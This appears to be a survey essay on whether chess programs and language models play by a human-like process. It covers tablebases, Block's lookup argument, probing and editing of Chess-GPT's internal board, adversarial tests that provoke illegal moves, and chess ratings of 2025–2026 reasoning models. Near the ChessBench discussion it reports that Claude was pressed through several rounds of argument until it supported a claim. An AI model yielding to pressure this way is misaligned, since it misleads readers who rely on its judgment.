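Every program described so far computes its moves during the game. For endgames with few pieces, a program can look them up instead. An endgame tablebase stores the result of every position with a given set of pieces. Programmers build it backwards, first marking all checkmates, then every position from which one move leads to a checkmate, then every position in which all the defender's moves lead to one of those, and so on until no more positions can be marked. The unmarked positions are draws.

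The Lomonosov tables, which cover all positions with up to seven pieces, take up 140 terabytes. Regan reports that the longest forced win in them lasts 545 moves. Much of this play makes no sense to people. Players used to assume that a king and rook defending against a king and queen should stay close together. Thompson's table for that endgame moved the rook far from its king, which delayed the loss for up to 31 moves. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to beat the table within the 50 moves the rules allow. Browne failed at first, but after long study he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

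A program that plays from a tablebase makes no errors in the positions the table covers, so it cannot have a human error pattern there. It also shares no concepts with human players, since each entry holds only a result and often a distance to the end. People worked out the principle behind the rook's odd-looking defence afterwards from the table's moves, and the table itself did not contain it.

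### Block's machine

A table covering the whole game of chess would resemble the table of stored conversations that Ned Block proposed in 1981 as an argument against the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. McDermott (2013) describes the procedure in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The machine has a list of every possible one-hour conversation in which its own side is sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. After each further sentence from the judge, it does the same with the whole conversation so far, until the hour is over. Block concluded that such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

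In the chess version, the table's keys would be lists of moves. To make the machine play at 1800 rather than perfectly, the builder could store a real 1800 player's replies. The machine would also reproduce that player's mistakes, so it would pass any test for a human pattern of errors without sharing human concepts or using a human process.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, a view he calls psychologism. The process doesn't have to be human-like. Block imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose psychology works on different principles, and says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". By the same reasoning, a chess search program might deserve to be called intelligent even though its understanding isn't human-like.

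Several replies challenge the argument itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism* holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott objects that the table might be an optimised version of a program that models a mind. Programmers routinely speed up code by storing results in advance, and a sufficiently extreme optimiser could automatically turn a thinking program into a table. If the original program had mental states, he argues, it isn't obvious that the table has none. His reply gives less support to the idea that a chess table plays by a human process, because a lookup skips the steps a person would take, however the table was made.

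The more practical objection is size. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott discusses, argue that the machine is irrelevant to Turing's test because nobody could actually build the table. The same objection applies to chess. Estimates of the number of legal positions are above $10^{44}$, so at one byte each, a complete table would need about $10^{30}$ times the storage of the Lomonosov tables. A table for a single player could be much smaller, since it needs only one reply to each of the opponent's moves. If that reduces the number of positions to its square root, as in alpha-beta's best case, about $10^{22}$ remain, which would still need tens of millions of times the Lomonosov storage.

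Therefore, no existing program of ordinary size can play whole games at 1800 from stored answers alone. To play at that level, a program of that size must exploit regularities that hold across many positions. According to McDermott, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed requiring a Turing Test candidate to be of reasonable size, so that it must compress information about the world instead of listing it.

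The compression argument largely rules out a lookup table as the explanation for an 1800 rating, but it doesn't show that the program uses the same regularities people do. The rules of chess are short, yet together with the backward procedure they determine all 140 terabytes of the Lomonosov tables. A six-ply search that counts material takes only a few kilobytes of code and plays at about club strength, but it contains no representation of a pin.

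## Looking inside a small chess language model: Chess-GPT

Developers write a training procedure that adjusts millions of numbers inside a language model until the model predicts text well. They don't specify the steps the model uses to choose a chess move or what any one of those numbers is for, so researchers have to examine the finished network to find out whether it tracks the board.

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the model in the 2023 reports of play at about 1800 Elo. OpenAI hasn't released the model's internal numbers, or parameters, so outsiders can study only its moves. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen says that those reports and an experiment with the board game Othello led him to train much smaller models of his own.

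### The Othello model

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any enemy discs they trap in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, yet its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data. They could read what stood on each square from the network's internal activity with about 98% accuracy. When they altered that activity to change the colour of one disc in the network's representation of the board, its predictions changed to match. Its predicted set of legal moves then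 contained an average of 0.12 errors for the new board, compared with 2.68 without the alteration.

Li and colleagues needed a small neural network to read the board because a simpler method got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the simpler method works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

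A second Othello model, trained on about 140,000 human championship games, gave worse results. It chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and attempts to edit its internal board mostly failed. This was a serious gap in the evidence, because ordinary language models learn from what people write, not from random sequences of legal moves.

### Karvonen's chess models

Karvonen (2024) suspected that the second Othello model had simply been trained on too few games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, he tested this with 16 million human games from Lichess. He trained one network with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and another with 16 layers and 50 million. Each was given games in PGN and trained only to predict the next character. After `1. e4 e5 2. N`, for example, the next character is usually `f`, because most players move a knight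 to f3 in this position.

The larger network makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and the smaller one 99.6%. If the larger network's errors were independent, it would attempt an illegal move in about 8% of 40-move games. A club player who can see the board attempts illegal moves far less often, though a blindfold player is the fairer comparison.

The larger network scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo, and the smaller one scored 46%. By the expected-score formula, 64% corresponds to a 100-point lead, so the larger network played at roughly 1400. The players in its training games averaged 1690. Karvonen checked 100 of the network's games and found that by the tenth turn every one differed from all the games in the training data, so it wasn't playing by copying them.

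### Reading the board with a linear probe

After each layer, the network represents the text so far as a list of 512 numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact from such a list. Karvonen trained a probe for every square and every layer:

$$P_{i,l} = \text{softmax}(A_l \cdot W_{i,l})$$

Here $A_l$ is the list of activations after layer $l$, and $W_{i,l}$ is a table of 512 by 13 weights for square $i$. Multiplying the two gives 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each of the six kinds of piece in each colour. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the option with the highest probability is the probe's prediction for the square. Karvonen fitted the weights on 10,000 games that were not in the network's training data and tested the probes on another 10,000.

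The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier might compute the position from traces of the move list in the network's activations. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of the moves gives the position, so an accurate reading means that the network has already done most of the computation needed to get from the moves to the position.

The best probe for the larger network classified 99.6% of squares correctly, which is about one error in every four positions. The best probe for the smaller network classified 99.1% correctly. Probes of untrained networks, whose parameters are still random, still got about 75% right, because at least half the squares are always empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game. F1 is a stricter score that combines the share of real pieces the probe finds with the share of its reported pieces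 that are really there. For the opponent's bishops, F1 was 0.996 in the trained 16-layer network and 0.480 in the untrained one.

Like the Othello network, Chess-GPT distinguishes "my" pieces from "their" pieces. Karvonen's probe for white and black pieces was only 86% accurate. He guesses that the network learns one procedure for choosing a move and uses it for both sides.

These probes test whether the model tracks which pieces are on which squares, but they provide little evidence about whether it shares human chess concepts. Other researchers have looked for more abstract features of chess by probing AlphaZero, a very strong network that learned by playing itself, and Maia-2, a network that imitates human players.

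### Deleting a piece

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network's moves depend on its internal board, Karvonen used an intervention, changing the activations to see whether the moves changed as predicted.

Suppose the network is about to move White's pawn from c2 to c3. The probe for c2 has 512 weights for "my pawn", one for each activation. Karvonen subtracted a multiple of these weights from the activations at several layers:

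$$x' = x - \alpha p$$

Here $x$ is the original list of activations, $p$ is the list of weights for the pawn, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The moves in the PGN text stayed the same, so they still implied a pawn on c2. Karvonen then sampled five new moves from the network and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn. He did this for 5,000 positions, each time deleting a piece that the network was about to move.

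The intervention raised the share of moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0% for the larger network and from 41.0% to 90.4% for the smaller one. Without it, the larger network's illegal moves mostly came from continuing to move the missing piece.

Suppressing a single pawn move, such as c2 to c3, without changing anything like a board wouldn't explain Karvonen's results. The edited network also began to make moves that are legal only if the piece is gone, such as putting a queen on the pawn's square. The share of moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, while 92.0% were legal on the altered board. At least 6.6% of all moves must therefore have been legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

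The edits were imprecise. In one example, deleting the pawn on c2 also weakened the probe's readings of the other white pawns, so some of the remaining illegal moves may come from the crude deletion method. When Karvonen tried a range of values of $\alpha$ for each move and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate reached about 98%. That figure overstates how well the method works, because he chose the size of each edit after seeing the results.

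### The skill vector

Estimating players' strength should help a model predict their moves, because a 1500 player and a 2100 player often choose different moves. Karvonen trained probes to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probes were correct 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% of the time on an untrained version of it.

Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, called the skill vector, is a list of 512 numbers for each layer. Adding it to the activations should make the network predict the moves of stronger players, and subtracting it should make the network predict those of weaker players. He tested this in 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level, both from the normal starting position and after 20 random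 moves. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Network and start | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Adding the vector helped only a little in games from the normal starting position. In games that began with random moves, it raised the larger network's score from 16.7% to 43.2%, a gain of about 230 rating points by the expected-score formula. The vector contains no information about the position, so the network must already have been able to choose the better moves.

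Karvonen's explanation is that 20 random moves look like the work of very weak players, so the network predicts what very weak players would do next. His skill probe classified 99.4% of the random-start games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. A club player given the same position would still look for the best move.

A language model's chess rating can therefore understate its ability, because a rating of 1800 describes the moves it predicts for the games that testers show it. If the model plays poorly in unfamiliar positions, it may have lost track of the board, or it may be imitating weak players.

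Imitation doesn't account for the whole drop. With the vector added, the larger network still scored only 43.2% after random moves, compared with 72.3% from the normal start. Random moves often leave one side far ahead. If they favour each side equally often, this pulls scores towards 50% but not below it, so the network probably plays worse in unfamiliar positions.

### An adversary that provokes illegal moves

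A legal-move rate of 99.8% is an average over ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, apply a much stricter standard, which they call soundness. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal sequence $s$ that leaves at least one legal move. A single illegal reply, in any game that the rules allow, shows that the model isn't sound. Few people could meet this standard blindfold.

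To find illegal replies, Balogh and Jelasity built an adversary that plays White against the model and makes only legal moves. For each legal move $a$, it looks up the probability that the model would give to every illegal reply $b$. It then plays the move for which the likeliest illegal reply has the highest probability:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

$M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability of reply $b$ after the sequence $s$ followed by $a$. An ordinary opponent cannot see these probabilities, so the adversary is far better at finding the model's weak spots.

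Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters, using six collections of games and four training methods. Three collections contained random legal games. The other three contained high-quality games from the Millionbase database, games played by Stockfish, and Karvonen's Lichess games. The usual method trains the network to predict the next token, which here is a square or the piece that a pawn promotes to. An alternative trains it to give equal probability to every legal continuation, so that it learns the rules instead of what good players prefer. Each method also has a version that trains the network to report the board position as the game proceeds.

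Every test began with ten moves from one of 1,000 training games. The table gives the percentage of games in which the adversary succeeded. It covers a variant of the adversary that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, which did better than the original against the ordinary Lichess network.

| Training games | Next token | Next token, with board | All legal moves | All legal moves, with board |
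|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.4 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 91.1 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 64.4 | 66.1 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 48.1 | 41.7 | 95.1 | 94.7 |

None of the networks is sound, although those trained on the three largest collections make legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. Training on more games generally helps. The network closest to Karvonen's, trained to predict the next token of Lichess games, fails in about half of its games against this adversary.

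The test makes some networks look worse than they are. Training games had at most 150 moves, counting both sides, and many networks became very unreliable when a test game ran longer. This particularly affects networks trained on all legal moves, which don't favor winning moves and so tend to play long games. Against an opponent that moved at random, the ordinary Lichess network's games lasted 50 moves on average, compared with 132 for the Lichess network trained on all legal moves.

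The test also counts a failure when the network predicts that an unfinished game has ended. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before checkmate or a draw under the rules, usually because someone resigns, so this is sometimes a reasonable prediction of what people do. But Balogh and Jelasity report that in almost all cases, most failures were illegal moves.

They suspected that the ordinary Lichess network seemed fairly robust because its own good moves led the game towards familiar positions. To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves. The original adversary's success rate rose from about 39% to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Even an opponent that moved at random, with no access to the network's probabilities, caused failures in 50% of games after 60 random moves, up from 11% after familiar openings.

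The network can't have learned these illegal moves by imitating weak players, because the Lichess records contain none. It has learned rules that work well in the positions people usually reach and less well in others.

Two of the most common errors across the networks were choosing a piece that couldn't legally move, perhaps because the king was in check, and breaking a rule in a more complicated way, such as castling illegally. People also overlook checks. Pawn moves caused the most trouble for the networks trained to predict the next token on large collections of human or Stockfish games. Illegal moves like these can come from a wrong picture of the board, a wrong rule or both, whereas trying to move a piece from an empty square clearly points to a wrong picture of the board.

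### Does the network use the board that probes find?

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board their probes found has no causal role in most of their models' predictions. This seems to contradict Karvonen's deletion experiment.

The researchers also used a second adversary, which chose legal moves to make the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. It did degrade the readings, but it caused the ordinary Lichess network to fail in only about 6% of games, fewer than random moves did. Only 19% of the network's illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded, so misread boards explain few of the errors.

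They also calculated which small change to the final layer's activations would most improve the probe's reading, and which would most improve the prediction of the next move. If the network relied on the board stored there, the two changes should have pointed in similar directions. In all 24 networks they were almost at right angles. Training a network to report the board didn't protect it much from the adversary either. For the Lichess network, this training raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% to nearly 100% but lowered the adversary's success rate only from 48.1% to 41.7%.

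The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, whereas Karvonen's successful edits were mostly in the middle of the network. Karvonen also tried editing one layer at a time in his 8-layer network. When he deleted a piece at the fifth layer, 85.5% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board. At the last layer the figure was 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% with no edit. A network could use its internal board in the middle layers to choose a move and still carry a copy to the last layer, where probes can read it but it no longer affects the move.

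The probes also differed. Balogh and Jelasity's identified pieces as white or black, an approach that had worked poorly for Karvonen. On the ordinary Lichess network, they misidentified about two squares per position, compared with one square in every four positions for Karvonen's best probe. Karvonen's network was also trained on PGN, which names the piece that moves, as in `Nf3`. Balogh and Jelasity's notation gives only the two squares, as in `g1f3`, so their networks had to infer which piece moved.

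Karvonen's experiment is better evidence on whether a network uses its internal board, because he changed that board and saw the moves change. Balogh and Jelasity mostly changed the games and measured whether the probe's errors coincided with the network's. Their results are better evidence on reliability. The two findings are compatible, because a network can use a nearly correct board and still apply the rules badly. A direct test would be to delete pieces from the internal board at the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks.

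### What legal moves can hide

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can almost always make legal moves without knowing the state of the game. They imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the grid is full. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

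A guessed move is more likely to be illegal in chess, where typically only 30 to 40 of the 4,032 possible pairs of starting and destination squares are legal moves. But two different positions may still allow nearly the same next moves, so if a model confuses them, the error can go unnoticed for some time.

Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations. In the compression test, the model receives two move sequences that lead to the same position and should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, it receives sequences that lead to different positions and should identify continuations that are legal after only one of them. A chess player who reaches the same position by two move orders needs only one set of plans for it, apart from details such as repetition.

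Their main example is a network trained on directions for the shortest routes between points in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of its turns were legal, and a probe identified the current intersection correctly 91% of the time. Yet it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on compression. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing its chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. Its routes were valid 99% of the time with no detours, 66% when 1% of turns were replaced, and 6% when 10% were replaced.

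They also tested the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained. The model trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction and played almost perfectly despite detours, while the model trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as detours began. Models seem to learn the rules of Othello better from random games because these cover many more kinds of position. The pattern is less clear in chess, where Balogh and Jelasity's networks trained on random games were easier to defeat than their ordinary Lichess network, at least from familiar openings.

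Even the more successful Othello model may not work from a single compact set of rules. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 2024 post by jylin04 and colleagues, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, as evidence that the model's picture of the game is fragmented. On this reading, the network combines many small rules, each covering a few squares or a common situation. Together they give the right board nearly all the time, so a probe succeeds, but they can fail in situations none of them covers. The same explanation would also fit the chess networks, which do well in ordinary games but break down when an adversary searches for gaps.

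The fragmented picture could simply result from training networks to predict moves without telling them what the board looks like. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) instead trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to report the complete position after every move, including castling rights, possible en passant captures and the move counters. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 parts are right.

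On new human games, the largest networks, with about 40 million parameters, were correct for 99.95% to 99.99% of positions. On random legal games of the same length, they were correct for 96.6% to 99.0%. They made these errors even though they had been given the right answer after every move during training. The gap was wider for smaller networks. Those with about 18 million parameters were correct for more than 99.8% of positions in human games and 92.5% to 98.1% in random ones.

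When the random games ran to their natural end, the best accuracy was only around 80%. Part of that drop may come from move counters higher than those common in human games, since one wrong counter makes an otherwise correct answer count as wrong. The games of matched length don't have this problem, and their errors show that the networks had partly learned where pieces usually stand in human games.

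People also rely on familiar arrangements of pieces, so a blindfold player would probably lose track of a random game sooner than a normal one. But that player could correct the mistake by replaying the moves from the start and applying the same rules to each.

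## Reasoning models at club strength in 2025 and 2026

Karvonen and others trained their networks only on chess games, whereas general language models learn from all kinds of text. Developers now train many of these general models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Given a chess position, such a reasoning model may write at length about threats and candidate moves before it names a move. The parameters of the strongest models are private, as are those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so outsiders can examine only the moves and the writing.

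### From 758 to about 1800

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 general models against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and non-reasoning models won 0.7%. Most of the non-reasoning models' games ended because the model failed to give a valid response. The best models then played Dragon 1, an engine whose levels correspond to chess.com ratings. The strongest was OpenAI's o3 at low effort, a setting that limits how much the model writes. Its rating was 758, compared with 611 for the average chess.com player.

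That summer a column in The Spectator called language models' chess "woeful". By September, Saplin had reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that newer models such as GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

The figures for late 2026 come from a public list based on more than 6,000 games. The models play each other and a few programs whose ratings come from thousands of games on Lichess, so the scale approximates Lichess ratings for slow games. The list also gives rough estimates of FIDE ratings, based on a survey of human players.

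| Model and effort | Released | Lichess-scale rating | 95% range | Games | FIDE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 2132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | Feb 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 2040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | Feb 2026 | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 | 1825 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | Oct 2026 | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 | 1806 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 1763 |
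| Gemini 3 Pro, high | Nov 2025 | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 | 1735 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 1652 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 | – |

The ranges are wide, and converting them to FIDE ratings makes them wider. GPT-6 Astra could be anywhere from about 1670 to 1920 by the list's own conversions. We can be fairly confident that several models now play at club strength, but we can't tell which of them is closest to 1800.

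The best model is rated about 900 points above o3, but Gemini 3 Pro had already made most of that gain by November 2025. Chess strength also doesn't follow general ability closely. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a year after o3, is rated only 378 at high effort, about level with the list's random player. The much older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which writes no reasoning, is rated 1643.

### One model, four ratings

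Other sources give Gemini 3.1 Pro very different ratings. *ChessBench* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's Claude about a benchmark of the same name, reports that the model ranks first on that benchmark with a rating of only 1149. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded a rating of 1869 on another leaderboard. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated 2201 from 32 games against engines.

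The ratings disagree partly because the scales start at different points. A player that moves at random has a fixed rating of 400 on the public list, while Kolasani and colleagues rate theirs at −122. But that can't explain why the gaps between players also differ. GPT-5.5 is 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in the ChessBench ratings, but more than 1,600 points behind on the public list at every effort level.

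The information a model receives greatly affects its score. On the public list, each request contains the position as a FEN and as a text diagram, all the moves so far, and any reasoning the model wrote earlier. In the standard version of LLM Chess, the model has to ask for the board and the legal moves with separate commands, and it never receives the earlier moves. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves into the request, the score of o4-mini at low effort against the random player rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. By the expected-score formula, that is a gain of about 400 Elo points, although with 30 games per version the estimate is very uncertain. Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7% when it could no longer ask for the legal moves.

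How much forfeits for illegal moves lower a rating depends on the opponents. Suppose a model forfeits a share $f$ of its games whoever it plays, and would otherwise have an expected score of $E$. Its actual expected score is

$$S = (1 - f)E$$

A model that forfeits a share $f$ of its games for illegal moves can score at most $1-f$, so its rating can't be more than $400 \log_{10}\frac{1-f}{f}$ points above its opponents', however well it plays the other games. The essay on ChessBench gives a "coherence" score, which is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is 0.810, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. If it forfeited 19% of its games, it would lose about 70 rating points when playing equals, and even against very weak opponents its rating could never be more than about 250 points above theirs.

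*ChessBench* attributes the low ratings to illegal moves. Illegal moves could explain a thousand-point gap only if most of the opponents were weak, and the essay doesn't say who they were. It is also a weak source for the diagnosis, because jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, describes pressing Claude through several rounds of argument until it supported the claim.

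The results for o3 fit the forfeit formula. At a rating of 758, o3 should score about 46% as Black against the Dragon level rated 750, but it scored 71.9%. It also did slightly better than predicted against the level rated 1375, so it must have done worse than predicted against the weakest levels. A human who comfortably beats a 750-rated opponent doesn't usually have trouble with one rated 250. Kolasani and colleagues counted timeouts and invalid responses as losses in these games, which would produce the pattern seen in o3's results.

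GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, is rated 1587 on the public list at high effort and 2071 in the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues. The two sources agree closely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their scales can't be far apart. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the 484-point gap, because the error ranges are about 170 points on the list and, by the formula that Kolasani and colleagues use, about 180 for the 32 test games. Bhaskar and colleagues started every game from one of two standard openings, which probably helps a language model. They also used only opponents rated 1978 or higher, so forfeits lowered the model's rating little, because it would usually have lost those games anyway.

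### Legal moves over a whole game

The models in the table above, leaving out o3, make legal moves on 98.2% to 99.8% of first attempts. GPT-6 Astra's rate at high effort is 99.5%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in a game of 40 moves is

$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 0.18$$

or nearly one game in five. At 98% it is more than half.

Club players at a board have much lower error rates. The comparison is a little unfair, because a FEN is a line of letters and numbers, and a person playing from one without setting up the pieces would probably make more errors. Playing from a FEN is still easier than blindfold play, since the model receives the current position before every move.

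The illegal attempts often don't affect the result, because the list's rules, which follow FIDE's, allow a model one retry and make only a second illegal move a loss. If 99.5% of a model's moves are legal and its errors are independent, it would make two or more illegal attempts in under 2% of 40-move games. Real errors probably cluster, because a model that has misread a position once may well misread it again. Even so, GPT-6 Astra would lose many more games if the first illegal move were a loss.

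### Two objections from 2025

In *LLMs aren't world models* (2025), the programmer Yossi Kreinin described playing chess against a language model. A friend who plays better than Kreinin had judged the model to be at least as good as himself. Kreinin avoided good opening moves because they would have appeared many times in the model's training data. At about move 10, the model tried to move a knight that wasn't there, and it soon lost. When he repeated the experiment in August 2025, the model lost track of the board by move 9. Kreinin argues that knowing where the pieces are hardly helps a model predict text about chess, so training does little to teach it this.

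In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher found a four-move sequence that led both versions of GPT-5 to make an illegal move. A similar sequence had worked on earlier models, including o3. Acher called this a very specific example, but not a good sign.

Acher's trap is consistent with the high legal-move rates on the public list, such as GPT-5's 100.0% over 22 games at medium effort. Balogh and Jelasity's small networks also had nearly perfect averages but failed against deliberately chosen moves. In the list's games, the model is also given the position at every turn, so a model that would lose track of the pieces in a long chat doesn't have to remember where they are.

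The broad version of Kreinin's claim no longer holds for newer models. Guessed moves would rarely be legal, so a model that makes a legal move on more than 99% of its first attempts must be working out which moves the position allows. His explanation also looks weaker, because even the small networks Karvonen trained only to predict the text of games learned to track the board. Outside chess, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model turning unfamiliar game environments into compact sets of logical rules. The model scored 62.7% on these games with the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could carry its earlier work forward.

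His practical advice to play odd moves and wait may still be good. The public list's maker predicts that people would beat these models more often than the ratings imply, because people are better at finding a systematic weakness and returning to it. Engines and other language models don't look for one. The prediction is plausible but untested, and DeepMind's searchless network earned a much higher rating against people than against programs, which is the opposite pattern.

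### Puzzles that no model has seen

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a set of 100 positions that appear nowhere else. A program plays the first six moves of each game at random, so familiar openings don't help, and then Stockfish takes over at a randomly drawn rating. Stockfish at full strength then searches the game for positions with a single best move that the weakened version missed. The program discards positions in which that move just captures an undefended piece or takes a more valuable piece with a less valuable one. Five games yield about one puzzle. The model receives the position in FEN notation and has to name the best move.

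Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles:

| Rating | Correct | Average minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2000 (chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 |

These scores don't follow the ratings closely, and each score could easily be off by 20 percentage points because there were so few puzzles. They support only a rough estimate that a player near 1800 would solve about half. Models scored 5.4 points lower on this sample than on the whole set on average, so the sample was slightly harder.

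When Epoch AI published the puzzles in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. That is below the 1700 player's result but within the margin of error, and it predates most of the models now rated near 1800. Bhaskar and colleagues tested two later models on 1,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess. They counted a first move as a mistake if it lowered the winning chances by at least 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake in 82.5% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol in 81.9%. But those puzzles are public and many are easier than Epoch AI's, so the higher scores don't show how much the models have improved at unfamiliar positions.

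### Written reasoning as evidence of a human process

In the Google announcement *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) says that language models rely on pattern recognition to narrow down the moves, in a way that "mirrors human play". Kelly points to the written thoughts of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which refer to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. This is similar to de Groot's main evidence, which was what players said while choosing a move.

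For some general models, the written reasoning clearly contributes to the play. On the public list, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 at minimal effort, 649 at low, 1866 at medium and 1755 at high. The model is the same at each setting and mainly the amount of reasoning changes, so the reasoning can hardly be just an explanation added after the move is chosen. Some of the gain comes from better board tracking. About one attempted move in thirteen is illegal at minimal effort, compared with about one in fifty at medium.

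This shows that the written steps help the model find its move, but not that they resemble a person's steps. The written steps may not be in ordinary language. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for the games it was learning.

Queen, a model from Princeton University, gives human-sounding explanations, but its moves come from an unusual source. Bhaskar and colleagues joined a small general language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. The language model can use the network's internal activations at many points. The researchers first trained the connection with questions about where pieces stood and which moves, captures and checks were possible, both in the current position and up to eight moves later.

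The researchers then taught the model to write explanations, starting with several thousand examples by GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of seven further rounds, the model analysed the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. The researchers used Stockfish to help filter out bad explanations and trained the model on the rest in the next round. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

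At the 1782 stage, Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version that replaced the Leela network with a written list of all the pieces and their squares, which contains the same information. This version lost all 32 games and was assigned a rating of 514, though its true strength could be lower. The share of tactical puzzles in which it avoided a mistake on the first move fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. A version that kept the network but skipped the training questions was also rated 514. The language model therefore needed both the network and the training to use it, and neither its general knowledge nor its ability to write about chess could replace them.

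Bhaskar and colleagues say that Queen doesn't just copy Leela's move and then justify it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This is weak evidence that Queen's words guide its choice, because even a small disturbance could change the preferred move in such positions.

Queen's explanations give more reason for doubt. In ordinary positions, its first move was sound 97.1% of the time, but the whole line it predicted was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time. So in about three positions out of ten, it supported a good move with faulty analysis. People do this too, and the general models did it in about a quarter of positions. But Queen also scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for using chess concepts correctly (2.76 out of 5 against 3.61), although it is rated over 600 points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and may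 have favoured its own style, but it also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a higher score than Queen.

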